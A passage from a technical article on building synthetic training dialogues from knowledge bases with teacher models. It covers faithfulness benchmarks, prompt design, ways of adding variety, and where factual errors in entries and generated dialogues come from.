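| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

The instruction matters most here. When told to use only the document, all five models repeated the falsehood 100% of the time. That figure probably leaves out replies that gave neither the true nor the false answer, since Jeripity Venkata elsewhere reports rates of "≥ .91" for groups of these questions. This is very good news for a developer with a reliable knowledge base. But if an entry gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the developer should expect the teacher to write "Sydney", even though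 it can answer correctly without the entry.

Without the instruction, some models accepted the false sentence less often when its subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it in 95% of cases when the subject was obscure and 72% when it was well known. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same drop, from 95% to 72%, after the models had first given their own answer.

That second version of the test resembles a dialogue that the teacher writes one turn at a time. If the assistant's first reply contains a fact from the teacher's memory rather than the entry, the teacher will read that fact before writing the next reply and may rely on it instead of the entry. None of these studies tested this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to repeat the restriction at every turn.

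### Longer texts

A one-line answer gives a model little room to add anything. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested longer replies based on a supplied document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, according to *Thomson* (2026), which uses the same test. A filter first rejects replies that fail to address the request, and three judge models then decide whether the document supports everything in the reply. The other column below comes from a separate part of the leaderboard, where models answered difficult factual questions from memory.

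| Model | Fully supported by the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |

These scores look dismal beside a row of 100s, but they count whole replies. Suppose that each statement in a reply has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 statements in a long reply are supported is then

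$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$$

which happens to match the best score in the table. A teacher can be right about nearly every statement and still put something unsupported in a quarter of its dialogues.

The two columns also show that faithfulness and factual knowledge don't necessarily improve together. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher on factual knowledge than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept to the document less often. A developer who picks a teacher for its general knowledge may therefore get one that is worse at keeping to the entry.

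Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting such errors, found a similar pattern shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. It had models summarise more than 7,700 articles and told them to use only the passage, not to infer, and not to use internal knowledge. Vectara's own detection model flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, but 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Error rates were higher for long and technical articles.

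*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a second test from Vectara's researchers. It covers question answering and turning data into text as well as summaries, and its judge model is given examples of errors that people have marked. Error rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* range from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B.

These figures are all for models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests involves writing a training dialogue. The figures still suggest that short entries are safer than long ones, so a developer with a long reference can split it into separate facts and have the teacher write about a few at a time.

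### The parts of a restrictive prompt

A prompt that tells the teacher to keep to the entry has six main parts. The wording below is an invented example for the hay fever entry from the previous section.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | "All medical content must come from the entry below. State it as written, even if you think it is wrong." |
| Permission to omit | "You may leave out a fact. If you use one, keep every condition attached to it." |
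| Ban on additions | "Add no causes, doses, advice or examples of your own. Greetings and sympathy are fine." |
| Answer for missing information | "If the user asks for something the entry lacks, the assistant says it does not have that information." |
| Output format | "Write two questions and two replies as JSON. Replies may be as short as the facts allow." |
| Citation | "After each medical statement, name the field of the entry it comes from." |

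None of the studies here removes these parts one at a time, so the evidence for them is uneven. The scope instruction, to use only the document, has the best support. In Jeripity Venkata's tests it removed the differences between models, although it came together with a ban on prior knowledge. The longer prompt in *OMNIA* supports the request to state the entry as written even if it seems wrong. The evidence for the ban on additions is weaker, because Kochelka and colleagues used such a ban throughout and so can't show what would happen without it.

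Permission to omit has not been tested separately. RefGPT's experiment with short references suggests that it matters, since GPT-3.5 stayed truthful by writing less than the prompt required. A minimum length works against this permission, as it did in DISC-MedLLM, and a demand for detail does too. The second half of the wording adds a condition because a teacher can mislead by leaving things out. For example, if it drops "before deciding to return to Little Elm", the reader will assume that Hampton went to Montverde.

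The answer for missing information is harder to get right. In *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) used a prompt with nearly all of these parts. They told the teacher, Mixtral-8x7B, to use no facts from outside the documents, to indicate when the documents held no answer, and to copy out the sentences that supported each reply. Mixtral-8x7B is an open model that is now well out of date.

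Human raters judged 73.1% of its answers correct. The figure was 83.6% on questions that the documents could answer, which implies that the raters accepted only about one in eight answers to the other questions. Lee and colleagues quote one good reply to a question that the document only partly answered. When asked how much the accounting firm Deloitte had given to a politician's campaign, the model described the firm as one of the largest contributors and added that the document didn't provide specific amounts.

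The hay fever dialogue would have a similar gap when the parent asks what to give a four-year-old. The assistant could name loratadine and say that it has no information about doses. If the developer also wants it to suggest asking a pharmacist, the prompt has to permit that, because the entry doesn't mention pharmacists.

Yang and colleagues tested how often GPT-3.5 followed the output template. In dialogues with a closing marker, it did so 97.4% of the time for three replies of 100 words, but only 86.5% for five replies of 600 words. This is the least worrying kind of failure, because software can easily catch a missing turn.

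Citations make additions easier to spot. An invented dose would have no field to cite, and software could compare "1620" with the 2013 in the cited field. A stricter method, used in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), has the model write a placeholder that refers to a field, which software then replaces with the field's value. A teacher that writes a placeholder for the date of a battle can't correct the date. The paper tests this on deliberately false data and suggests that the resulting texts contained slightly less information than ordinary ones. Neither method would have helped with the Montverde Academy error, because the teacher could have cited the right sentence and still misreported it. The developer should strip the citations before training, unless the student is meant to produce them.

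A developer who suspects errors in the knowledge base could add a separate field, as a seventh part, where the teacher flags any fact as possibly wrong while keeping the dialogue faithful to the entry. That would preserve warnings that are lost when the teacher only follows the entry. It would probably work best for well-known facts. On the obscure facts that Kochelka and colleagues used, even the best model's flags would often have been wrong.

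## How is variety added, and what does it cost?

A teacher that keeps strictly to a short entry tends to write much the same dialogue from it each time, so developers add variety. They can change the wording, the person asking and their situation, the structure of the conversation, or the facts it covers. The table shows each kind of variety applied to one fact from the invented hay fever entry, that loratadine is a medicine for hay fever.

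| What varies | Example | What the teacher might add |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "For hay fever, one medicine is loratadine." | A stronger claim, such as "the best medicine" |
| Asker and situation | A bus driver asks what to take before a shift. | A claim about drowsiness, which the entry doesn't cover |
| Dialogue structure | The user says there is nothing to take for hay fever, and the assistant disagrees. | Arguments from the teacher's own memory |
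| Facts covered | The user asks what causes hay fever, then what to take. | An invented link, such as loratadine keeping pollen out of the nose |

Dialogue structure is the least familiar of these. *Raw Text is All you Need* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines six types of exchange. A question can lead to an answer or a clarifying question, a statement to an inquiry or an explanation, and an opinion to agreement or a rebuttal. For each turn, the teacher picks a type, searches the source document for relevant passages, and then writes. GPT-3.5's dialogues covered 41% of each science document with this method, compared with 21% when it was simply asked for a dialogue. GPT-4, acting as judge, also rated them more faithful to the document, at 4.39 out of 5 compared with 3.67.

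Varied structure therefore doesn't have to make dialogues less faithful, although the search may be mostly responsible for this result. A fixed list of types can also force an unnatural reply. In the researchers' example of a rebuttal, one speaker calls a film really good, and the other says "No" and cites its 9.5 rating as proof that it is good.

### Why one wording is not enough

A student model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

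| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

More repetition of a single biography didn't help, even with a larger model and 1,350 passes over the text. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. For models trained on one version, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until the word just before it. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person, so it failed to answer questions that gave only the name. For models trained on five reworded and reordered versions, the classifier could identify almost every detail straight after the name.

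This explains why changing the order helped more than changing the words. It also suggests that dialogues should not always present facts in the same order. If every conversation about a disease covers symptoms, then cause, then medicine, the student may learn to produce the medicine only after the cause.

Two other results could save a developer money. Varying the biographies of some people also improved answers about the rest. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography each. However, these models were trained only on invented biographies and questions about them, whereas a developer usually starts with a student already trained on a large part of the internet.

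### Asking in reverse

Rewording leaves another gap, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and the description in the same order.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
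|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, but the model did not learn from them that such facts are reversible. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Language models can easily make the same inference when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling the fact rather than in the logic.

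*Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) concludes that paraphrases in the original direction can't fix this and that the training text has to be reversed. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

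Dialogues allow a more natural solution. The teacher writes one conversation in which the user asks what to take for hay fever and another in which the user asks what loratadine is for. But reversing a triple can produce a misleading answer. The triple (cancer, may cause, weight loss) supports a good answer to "What can cancer cause?" If the user asks what causes weight loss, a reply that names only cancer is faithful to the triple but needlessly frightening. Before writing the reversed dialogue, the developer should collect every triple in the graph that ends in weight loss.

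### Variety in fine-tuning

A more recent experiment is closer to the developer's situation. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on this statement repeated in two fixed formats. They trained others on 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in a particular situation, and contrasts with ordinary metals.

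The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under lenient marking, a student could pass by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Strict marking required it to say that the vessel would melt. Students trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because they could often recite a fact but not use it. The gap was 3 or 4 points for students trained on varied examples. Training longer on the repeated statements did not consistently improve scores on questions that required students to use the fact.

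In another test, more relevant to choosing what kind of variety to add, the researchers replaced the repeated statements with 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or a paraphrase of it, with no worked applications. That alone reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit came without asking the teacher for new situations or consequences.

Variety also reduced forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, then asked about the first nineteen. Under strict marking, it answered 1% of the questions correctly after repeated statements and 46% after varied examples. The improvement came from teaching the later facts through varied examples, which left the model much better at recalling earlier facts, however it had first learned them. A developer who adds a few new entries to an existing student should therefore vary those entries,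 or the student may lose access to the old ones. Even 46% is poor for a model that should know a field, so training on old and new entries together is probably safer.

*User as Engram* (2026) found a similar pattern when it wrote four facts directly into a model's memory. When a fact was stored in one phrasing, the model answered half of the reworded questions on average, mostly those that ended in the same words as the stored phrasing. Storing the fact in all five test phrasings raised this to 100%, as expected, since no new phrasings were left to test.

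### How ProKG-Dial spreads dialogues across a graph

Rewording dialogues doesn't add entries that none of them cover. A random walk through a knowledge graph keeps returning to entries with many links and may hardly ever reach the others. *ProKG-Dial* tries to cover more of the graph while keeping each conversation on one topic. It uses CMeKG, the medical graph also used for DISC-MedLLM.

The method begins by splitting the graph into communities, groups of entities with many links among themselves. Software turns each entity into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together, and merges linked entities whose embeddings are similar enough. The Louvain algorithm then moves entities between groups as long as this raises modularity, which measures how much denser the links within groups are than expected by chance. Hay fever, pollen and loratadine would probably end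 up in one community, and broken bones in another.

Within a community, the software starts at one entity and weights its relations by their meaning and by the structure of the graph. It follows the highest-weighted relation, prunes paths that repeat earlier ones, and continues from the next entity. At each step, one language model writes a question from the dialogue so far and the path through the graph, and a second model writes the answer.

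The prompt limits each question or answer to 30 characters, which is short even in Chinese, the language of the graph. This leaves little room to add outside facts, although the prompt doesn't ban them and the published algorithm lets the answer come from "domain knowledge or graph".

Two filters then remove near-duplicates. One converts each dialogue into an embedding and deletes one of any pair that is too similar. The other compares the triples behind two dialogues using Jaccard overlap, the number of triples they share divided by the number that appear in either:

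$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one hay fever dialogue uses the triples for sneezing, pollen and loratadine, and another uses those for pollen, loratadine and the hospital department. They share two triples out of four, so

$$J = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

If the developer has set the limit at 0.4, the software deletes one of them.

This filter doesn't check whether either dialogue is true. If one dialogue keeps to its triples and another uses the same triples but adds a wrong dose, their overlap is 1, and the software may delete the faithful one. The filter also reduces variety of wording. Five dialogues that explain the same triple in five ways have an overlap of 1 with each other, so only one would survive, although the experiments on biographies and Zorvathine suggest keeping all five. *ProKG-Dial* acknowledges that its filtering may remove valid variations. It would be better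 to limit the number of dialogues per triple and use the embedding filter only for nearly word-for-word copies.

After filtering, 7,200 dialogues remained. To test the parts of the method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on dialogues produced in four ways. They scored the model's answers with BLEU-1, which roughly measures how many of their words also appear in a reference answer.

| Training dialogues | BLEU-1 |
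|---|---|
| Random walks through the whole graph | 0.305 |
| Random walks within communities | 0.332 |
| Guided walks through the whole graph | 0.344 |
| Guided walks within communities (the full method) | 0.391 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.357 |

*ProKG-Dial* presents the first four scores as evidence that both parts are essential. The last row, from a separate comparison in the paper, makes them harder to interpret, because three of the four training sets left the student with a lower score than no training. The full method raised the score by only 0.034.

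The reference answers were also synthetic, taken from 1,600 dialogues that the full method had produced. A student trained on that method's other dialogues had practised the test's style, including its very short answers, which could account for much of the lead. If a reference answer contained a medical error, a student that repeated the error would score higher. Three experts gave 200 dialogues between 4.78 and 4.87 out of 5 for "semantic accuracy", but the paper takes this to mean that the answers were relevant to their questions.

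### What the measures of variety miss

The simplest measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different sequences of n words in a dataset divided by the total number of such sequences. For example, "Loratadine treats hay fever" contains three two-word sequences. Writing it twice gives six sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.5. If the second sentence is instead "Loratadine relieves hay fever", a useful rewording, five of the six are different and the score rises to 0.83. The false statement "Loratadine treats broken bones" would also raise it to 0.83, because distinct-n doesn't measure accuracy.

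*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares seven levels of variety, measured by distinct-5, in two kinds of synthetic data: short stories and questions about long texts. Student models trained on more varied data did better, though never as well as those trained on real data. The most varied stories were also the least like real ones, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the harm from this drift can outweigh the benefit of variety.

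To make the question sets less varied, they replaced new questions with rewordings of existing ones, and students did worse. This need not contradict the biography experiment, because these students had the text in front of them and did not have to recall facts from memory. They were practising a skill, for which new questions are more useful than rewordings.

Other metrics use embeddings to measure how widely the examples are spread. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) compares the embeddings of a synthetic dataset with those of a reference set. Its scores correlated with how well Llama-3.2-1B performed after training on synthetic school maths problems, so a developer could use them to compare datasets before training. Unlike distinct-n, embeddings can show that two differently worded sentences are about the same thing. But the embeddings of two replies that differ only in a dose,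 such as 5 mg versus 10 mg, will usually be very close together, and a false statement on an unusual topic will count as added variety.

Measures like these can still show when a method of adding variety isn't working. Developers often give the teacher a persona, a description of the person asking, on the assumption that more detail produces more varied text. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) tested this on creative writing. Personas increased variety of wording with larger models, but fine detail made no noticeable difference, so a developer who only wants different wording can leave it out. The study didn't measure variety of meaning, and a detailed persona might still lead to different questions.

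### Choosing examples where the student is weak

Developers can also save effort by writing more dialogues about what the student doesn't know. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGen*, find these gaps by questioning the student before training. For each link in a knowledge graph, a stronger model writes several true statements and their negations, and the student says yes or no to each. If $p_j$ is the probability that the student gives to the correct reply to statement $j$, and there are $n$ statements and $n$ negations, its "comprehension loss" for that link is

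$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n}\log p_j$$

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.9 to "yes" for "Loratadine is a medicine for hay fever", but only 0.4 to "no" for its negation. The loss is about 0.51, compared with 0.11 if both probabilities were 0.9. The student may recognise the sentence without having learned the fact well, so GraphGen gives the link a higher priority.

The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already learned most of the facts. Training on less than 5% of the generated data, chosen for high loss, gave it much of the performance it reached with the full set. It learned more from the 30% with the highest loss than from the 30% with the lowest. Prioritising by loss mattered much less when GraphGen chose which neighbouring links to combine in one example.

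GraphGen assumes that every link in the graph is true, so it is risky to use on a knowledge base with errors. If an entry gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a student model that has learned the correct answer will reject the entry, and the loss will be high. The method will then put the false entry near the top of the list for extra training. The list could be very useful if a person reviewed it before training, because a firm rejection means either that the student has a gap in its knowledge or that the entry is wrong.

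Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, look instead for areas that the training data covers thinly. They map existing examples by the student's embeddings, pick two on opposite sides of a sparse region, and average their embeddings. The student turns the average back into text, and the teacher uses that text and the two original examples to write a new problem. With 500 new examples, Mistral 7B answered 62.0% of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 35.4% when the starting examples were chosen at random. With 4,500, the gap narrowed, with scores of 74.6% and 72.3%.

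Maths problems can be invented, so a new one halfway between two others can be sound. But there may be no medical fact halfway between two entries, and a teacher model asked for one might make it up, much as a template filled at random can produce a question with no possible answer. For a knowledge base, it is safer to measure gaps by counting the entries that have no dialogue yet.

### The price of each addition

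Small error rates add up across many versions of an entry, just as they do across a long reply. Suppose a careful teacher writes 24 dialogues for each entry, with three medical claims in each, and every claim has a 1% chance of going beyond the entry. The chance that at least one of the 72 claims does so is

$$1-0.99^{72}\approx 0.52$$

About half of the entries would then have at least one unsupported claim in their dialogues. If an entry itself is wrong, all 24 versions will repeat the mistake in different words. Most of the facts O'Neill and colleagues used contradict ordinary knowledge, so their results show that varied examples can make false statements usable too.

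The risk is lowest for rewording, because the teacher needs no new information. Strict instructions can limit it further. The paraphrasing prompt in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) asks for different wording, structure and length, but requires every version to state the same fact, keep the key name in the same form and add nothing.

Even a simple rewording can go wrong, though. In *VWEN* (2026), a project on Vietnamese paraphrasing, the base model answered 23% of the questions it was asked to paraphrase. Training on paraphrased questions reduced this to under 1%. In the same project, the rewordings that added the most variety were also the hardest to check. The best judge of whether two sentences meant the same thing did worst on pairs with very different wording, scoring 0.61 when the meaning had changed and 0.71 when it hadn't.

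Some methods go well beyond rewording. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), a model proposes its own ways to study a document, including paraphrases, questions and concept maps. EntiGraph, discussed in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), has a model write about entities in a document and the relations between them. The researchers checked 150 of the resulting sentences by hand and found that about half were subjective and nearly all the rest were factual. They attribute this accuracy to the simplicity of the source articles and expect more fabrication with harder material, such as research papers. A medical knowledge base is probably closer to the harder material.

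New askers and situations carry a different risk, because they change what a good answer must contain. The fact about loratadine is enough for someone who is just curious, but the parent of the four-year-old needs a dose, which the entry lacks.

In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026), Lyu, Tang and colleagues plan the variety in advance. A language model lists what a user might look for in a document and how that need could vary, then combines the two into a plan for each question. They are training search models, so they need only questions. Dialogues also need answers, so a developer writing them could use the same method but accept a plan only if the entry contains what that user would need. The hay fever entry would support a question from someone who has forgotten the name of the medicine, but not the parent's question.

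## Where do the errors come from?

False statements can enter at any point between a fact's original source and the finished dialogue. Some are already in the structured data. Others arise when software combines entries or fills in a template, or when the teacher model rewrites the facts and adds its own.

### False and outdated entries

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets based on knowledge graphs. One pair asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis but gives the answer as 2005. Another names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, although his term ended in 2016. A teacher model that keeps strictly to that entry will write a fluent dialogue that repeats the error.

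On average, only 57% of the pairs in a collection were correct. The researchers also marked down incomplete answers and badly worded questions, so the remaining 43% is not the share of underlying facts that are false.

Error rates for single facts are usually lower but vary a lot. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) and *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) list the results of hand checks on three general graphs. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a graph that a language model extracted from drug leaflets, and *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes one that a language model wrote from memory.

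| Knowledge base | Facts checked by people | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO, general facts | 1,386 | 1% |
| NELL, sports facts | 1,860 | 9% |
| DBpedia, general facts from 2015 | 9,344 | 15% |
| *MEDAKA*, drug leaflets | 3,549 | 0.9%, plus 2.5% partly correct |
| *GPTKB 2.0*, general facts | 200 | 2%, plus 3.5% uncertain |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The checkers compared the drug facts with the leaflets, so a mistake in a leaflet would count as correct. Shami and colleagues judge facts as of the date of the graph, so a DBpedia entry that was right in 2015 but is now out of date doesn't count as an error. The result for a language model's memory also depends heavily on the version. In *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which GPT-4.1 generated, 19.5% of the triples were false.

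Medical graphs can have a much higher error rate than the drug-leaflet graph. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), experts found errors in 859 (45%) of 1,888 triples extracted from clinical guidelines. Those triples came from a test set, which may not represent the whole graph.

*KGCQual* (Misra et al., 2026) identifies extraction as the main source of error when software builds a graph from text. *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection in Noisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020) reports that one biomedical graph acquired the triple (Denmark, part of, neurons) this way. That triple is obviously false, but extraction can also swap the two ends of a triple. The resulting error can look much more plausible, as in "weight loss may cause cancer," and a teacher could easily write a dialogue about it.

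### Two accounts of CMeKG

CMeKG, the medical graph behind both DISC-MedLLM and ProKG-Dial, shows how hard it can be to find out where entries come from. In the DISC-MedLLM paper, Bao and colleagues call their medical knowledge graphs a reliable source and describe them as "from human labeled". According to *ProKG-Dial*, CMeKG's makers used natural language processing, text mining and "human-machine collaboration", and drew on medical coding standards, clinical guidelines and treatment protocols.

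Both accounts could be partly right. People may have labelled examples for the software to learn from, or corrected some of what it extracted. But CMeKG has more than a million links between entities. At one minute per link, checking them all would take one person over eight years of full-time work, and Shami and colleagues put the time at several minutes per fact. It would be unwise to assume a person approved every entry.

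Neither paper gives an error rate for the graph. Developers should check a random sample before using it, because "human-labelled" could describe anything from a fully reviewed database to a text-mining project with some human help.

### Wrong joins

Two correct entries can produce a false one if software wrongly treats them as describing the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found a question about what George Wilson does for a living. That name belongs to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, and several athletes. A program that matches entries by name could assign one man's job to another.

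Medical abbreviations carry the same risk. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. If software merges their entries, the teacher may tell a user with multiple sclerosis that the disease has narrowed a heart valve. The dialogue would match the merged entry, and each original fact would still be true of the right disease.

A link can also be too general. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) counts a link as wrong if a more specific concept was available. If a program links "hay fever" to the broad concept "allergy", the teacher might receive advice about severe food allergies and recommend carrying an adrenaline injector for hay fever.

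### Questions with a false premise

Developers often produce questions in bulk by filling gaps in a template, such as "How do I apply for a [degree] at [university]?" Software fills each gap with a random value from a list, so it may pair a real degree with a real university that doesn't offer it.

In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) used templates like this to generate conversations about studying abroad. One question was about an "MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School", which doesn't exist. The teacher, Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered as if it did and made up the entry requirements.

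Such combinations can be very common. With 20 universities and 20 degrees, a template produces 400 questions. If each university offers eight of the degrees, 240 of those questions are about programmes that don't exist.

The prompt made these errors more likely. It told Gemini that it was an experienced adviser and asked for a structured response ending in "Action Steps", but didn't suggest that the question might be mistaken. If a question asked about a programme that didn't exist, it was hard to give useful steps for applying without inventing details. For each follow-up question, the prompt supplied a summary of the previous answer and told Gemini to build on it, so an invented programme could carry over into the rest of the conversation.

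A developer can avoid most of this by drawing complete combinations from a list of real programmes instead of filling each gap separately. The prompt should also let the assistant reject a false premise, because a false belief in the user's turn is harmless, and even useful for training, if the assistant corrects it.

### Lost qualifiers, units and negations

A triple has no field for the conditions under which a fact holds. If a guideline recommends 10 mg of loratadine a day for adults, an extraction program may store this as (loratadine, daily dose, 10 mg), which appears to apply to everyone. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* calls this "conditional generalization" and lists it as one of five error types in its graph. The lost condition may be the stage of a disease, the group of patients or the treatment they are already receiving.

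The developer can't detect this loss by comparing the dialogue with the entry. They need the original passage, so the graph in that project links each triple to its source.

Losses like these may be more common than outright mistakes. When people checked drug leaflets for *MEDAKA*, they marked 88 relations as partly correct, a label for incomplete facts, and 34 as incorrect.

The teacher can also leave out important information when it rewrites a correct entry. For example, if an entry gives a dose of "15 mg per kilogram" and the dialogue gives "15 mg", a child who weighs 20 kg would get 15 mg instead of 300 mg. If the entry is "Do not give aspirin to children under 16", dropping the word "not" reverses the advice. A length limit can also remove a condition, as when the *SMILE* project cut off the ends of long answers.

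### Unsupported additions

If a prompt requires more detail than the entry contains, the teacher often adds whatever is most common in its training data, such as the adult dose in the hay fever example. These additions tend to be wrong for everyone except the typical user.

Others are wrong for everybody. In Hosen's training data, the most common failure was an invented specific detail that sounded as if it had a source, such as a minimum test score. Vague additions such as "requirements vary" are much less likely to mislead.

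A teacher can also replace a fact in the entry with one from memory, as Llama 4 Scout did with the date of the Battle of White Mountain.

### Missing context

Some context applies to a whole knowledge base but isn't stated in any of its entries. For example, a database of Australian law might contain the entry "Minimum age to buy alcohol: 18". Everyone who uses the database knows it covers Australia, but the teacher sees only the entry. The student may later repeat the age to someone in the United States, where it is 21.

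The user's messages can also lack context. An entry may list doses for three age groups, but if the user in the dialogue never mentions an age, the assistant has to choose one dose, list all three or ask for the age. A student trained on dialogues where the assistant chooses one will learn to do the same instead of asking.

The first problem is easy to fix by adding the country, the date and the intended audience to every entry before it goes to the teacher. Fixing the second requires a prompt that tells the assistant to ask for missing information or to state the condition with the answer.

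### Random and systematic errors

Some errors are random, meaning that they differ from one dialogue to the next. For example, GPT-3.5 misread the passage about R. J. Hampton's school transfer, but it might have read the passage correctly on another attempt. Systematic errors recur wherever the developer reuses the same entry, template or prompt, so ten dialogues written from the entry on Peru will all name Humala.

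Systematic errors can also affect many entries at once. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026) compared the types of the entities in DBpedia triples with the types each relation expects. One triple gave "Baghdad" as the occupation of Ibn al-Tilmidh, where DBpedia expects a job. Of about 120,000 triples on 1,000 important topics, 19,648 had a contradiction like this.

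Some of those triples are true. DBpedia defines "academic discipline" as a property of academic journals only, so the check would reject a correct triple linking Albert Einstein to physics. The check would also accept a wrong birthplace, as long as it was a place. The pattern is still informative, because eight relations, including "hometown" and "producer", accounted for 62% of the contradictions in a separate sample of 1,000 random topics.

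An older study of DBpedia, *Typing Errors in Factual Knowledge Graphs* (2021), found similar clusters. Fewer than 15% of the entries labelled as mayors or governors were mislabelled, compared with 73% of those labelled as programming languages. Most entries on a subject can therefore be wrong even when the average error rate is low.

Systematic errors matter more for training than random ones because they repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose 100 dialogues give the dose of a drug, and only 40 are right. If the other 60 are split evenly between six wrong doses, each wrong dose appears ten times, and the right one is still the most common. But if all 60 give the same wrong dose, that dose is the most common.

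In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In others, they all followed one false rule for each type of problem.

He then compared the probability each model gave the correct solution with the combined probability it gave every wrong solution his program could have generated. A model that copied the proportions in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when trained on random errors. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. When the models wrote their own solutions, the one trained on random errors got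 52.8% right and the one trained on the false rule got 35.5% right.

Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast. The model also preferred the false solution more often when the false rule was more frequent, in 72% of comparisons when the rule made up 60% of the examples and in 90% when it made up 80%.

The advantage against random errors was modest, and the three smallest models didn't show it on this measure. The consistent rules also had an exception. The 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct version 55.6% of the time when a rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution.

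Krestnikov studied small models learning arithmetic and makes no claim about commercial ones. A student in a dialogue project also starts with knowledge from its original training, which may contradict a false entry. But Krestnikov's training data included a correct solution to every problem. If an entry is false and the teacher follows it, none of the dialogues written from it will contain the correct answer.

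*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that language models repeat errors from their training data, and that later stages of training reduce some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. For many developers, fine-tuning on the dialogues is the last stage, so no later training corrects the errors a model learns from them.

Systematic errors are at least easier to fix than random ones. Correcting the entry on Peru and regenerating its dialogues removes all ten mistakes, whereas ten random errors require ten separate corrections.

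### How small rates add up

Suppose a dialogue makes 12 factual claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{12}\approx 0.114$$

so 11.4% of dialogues contain an error. In a set of 10,000 dialogues, that is about 1,140.

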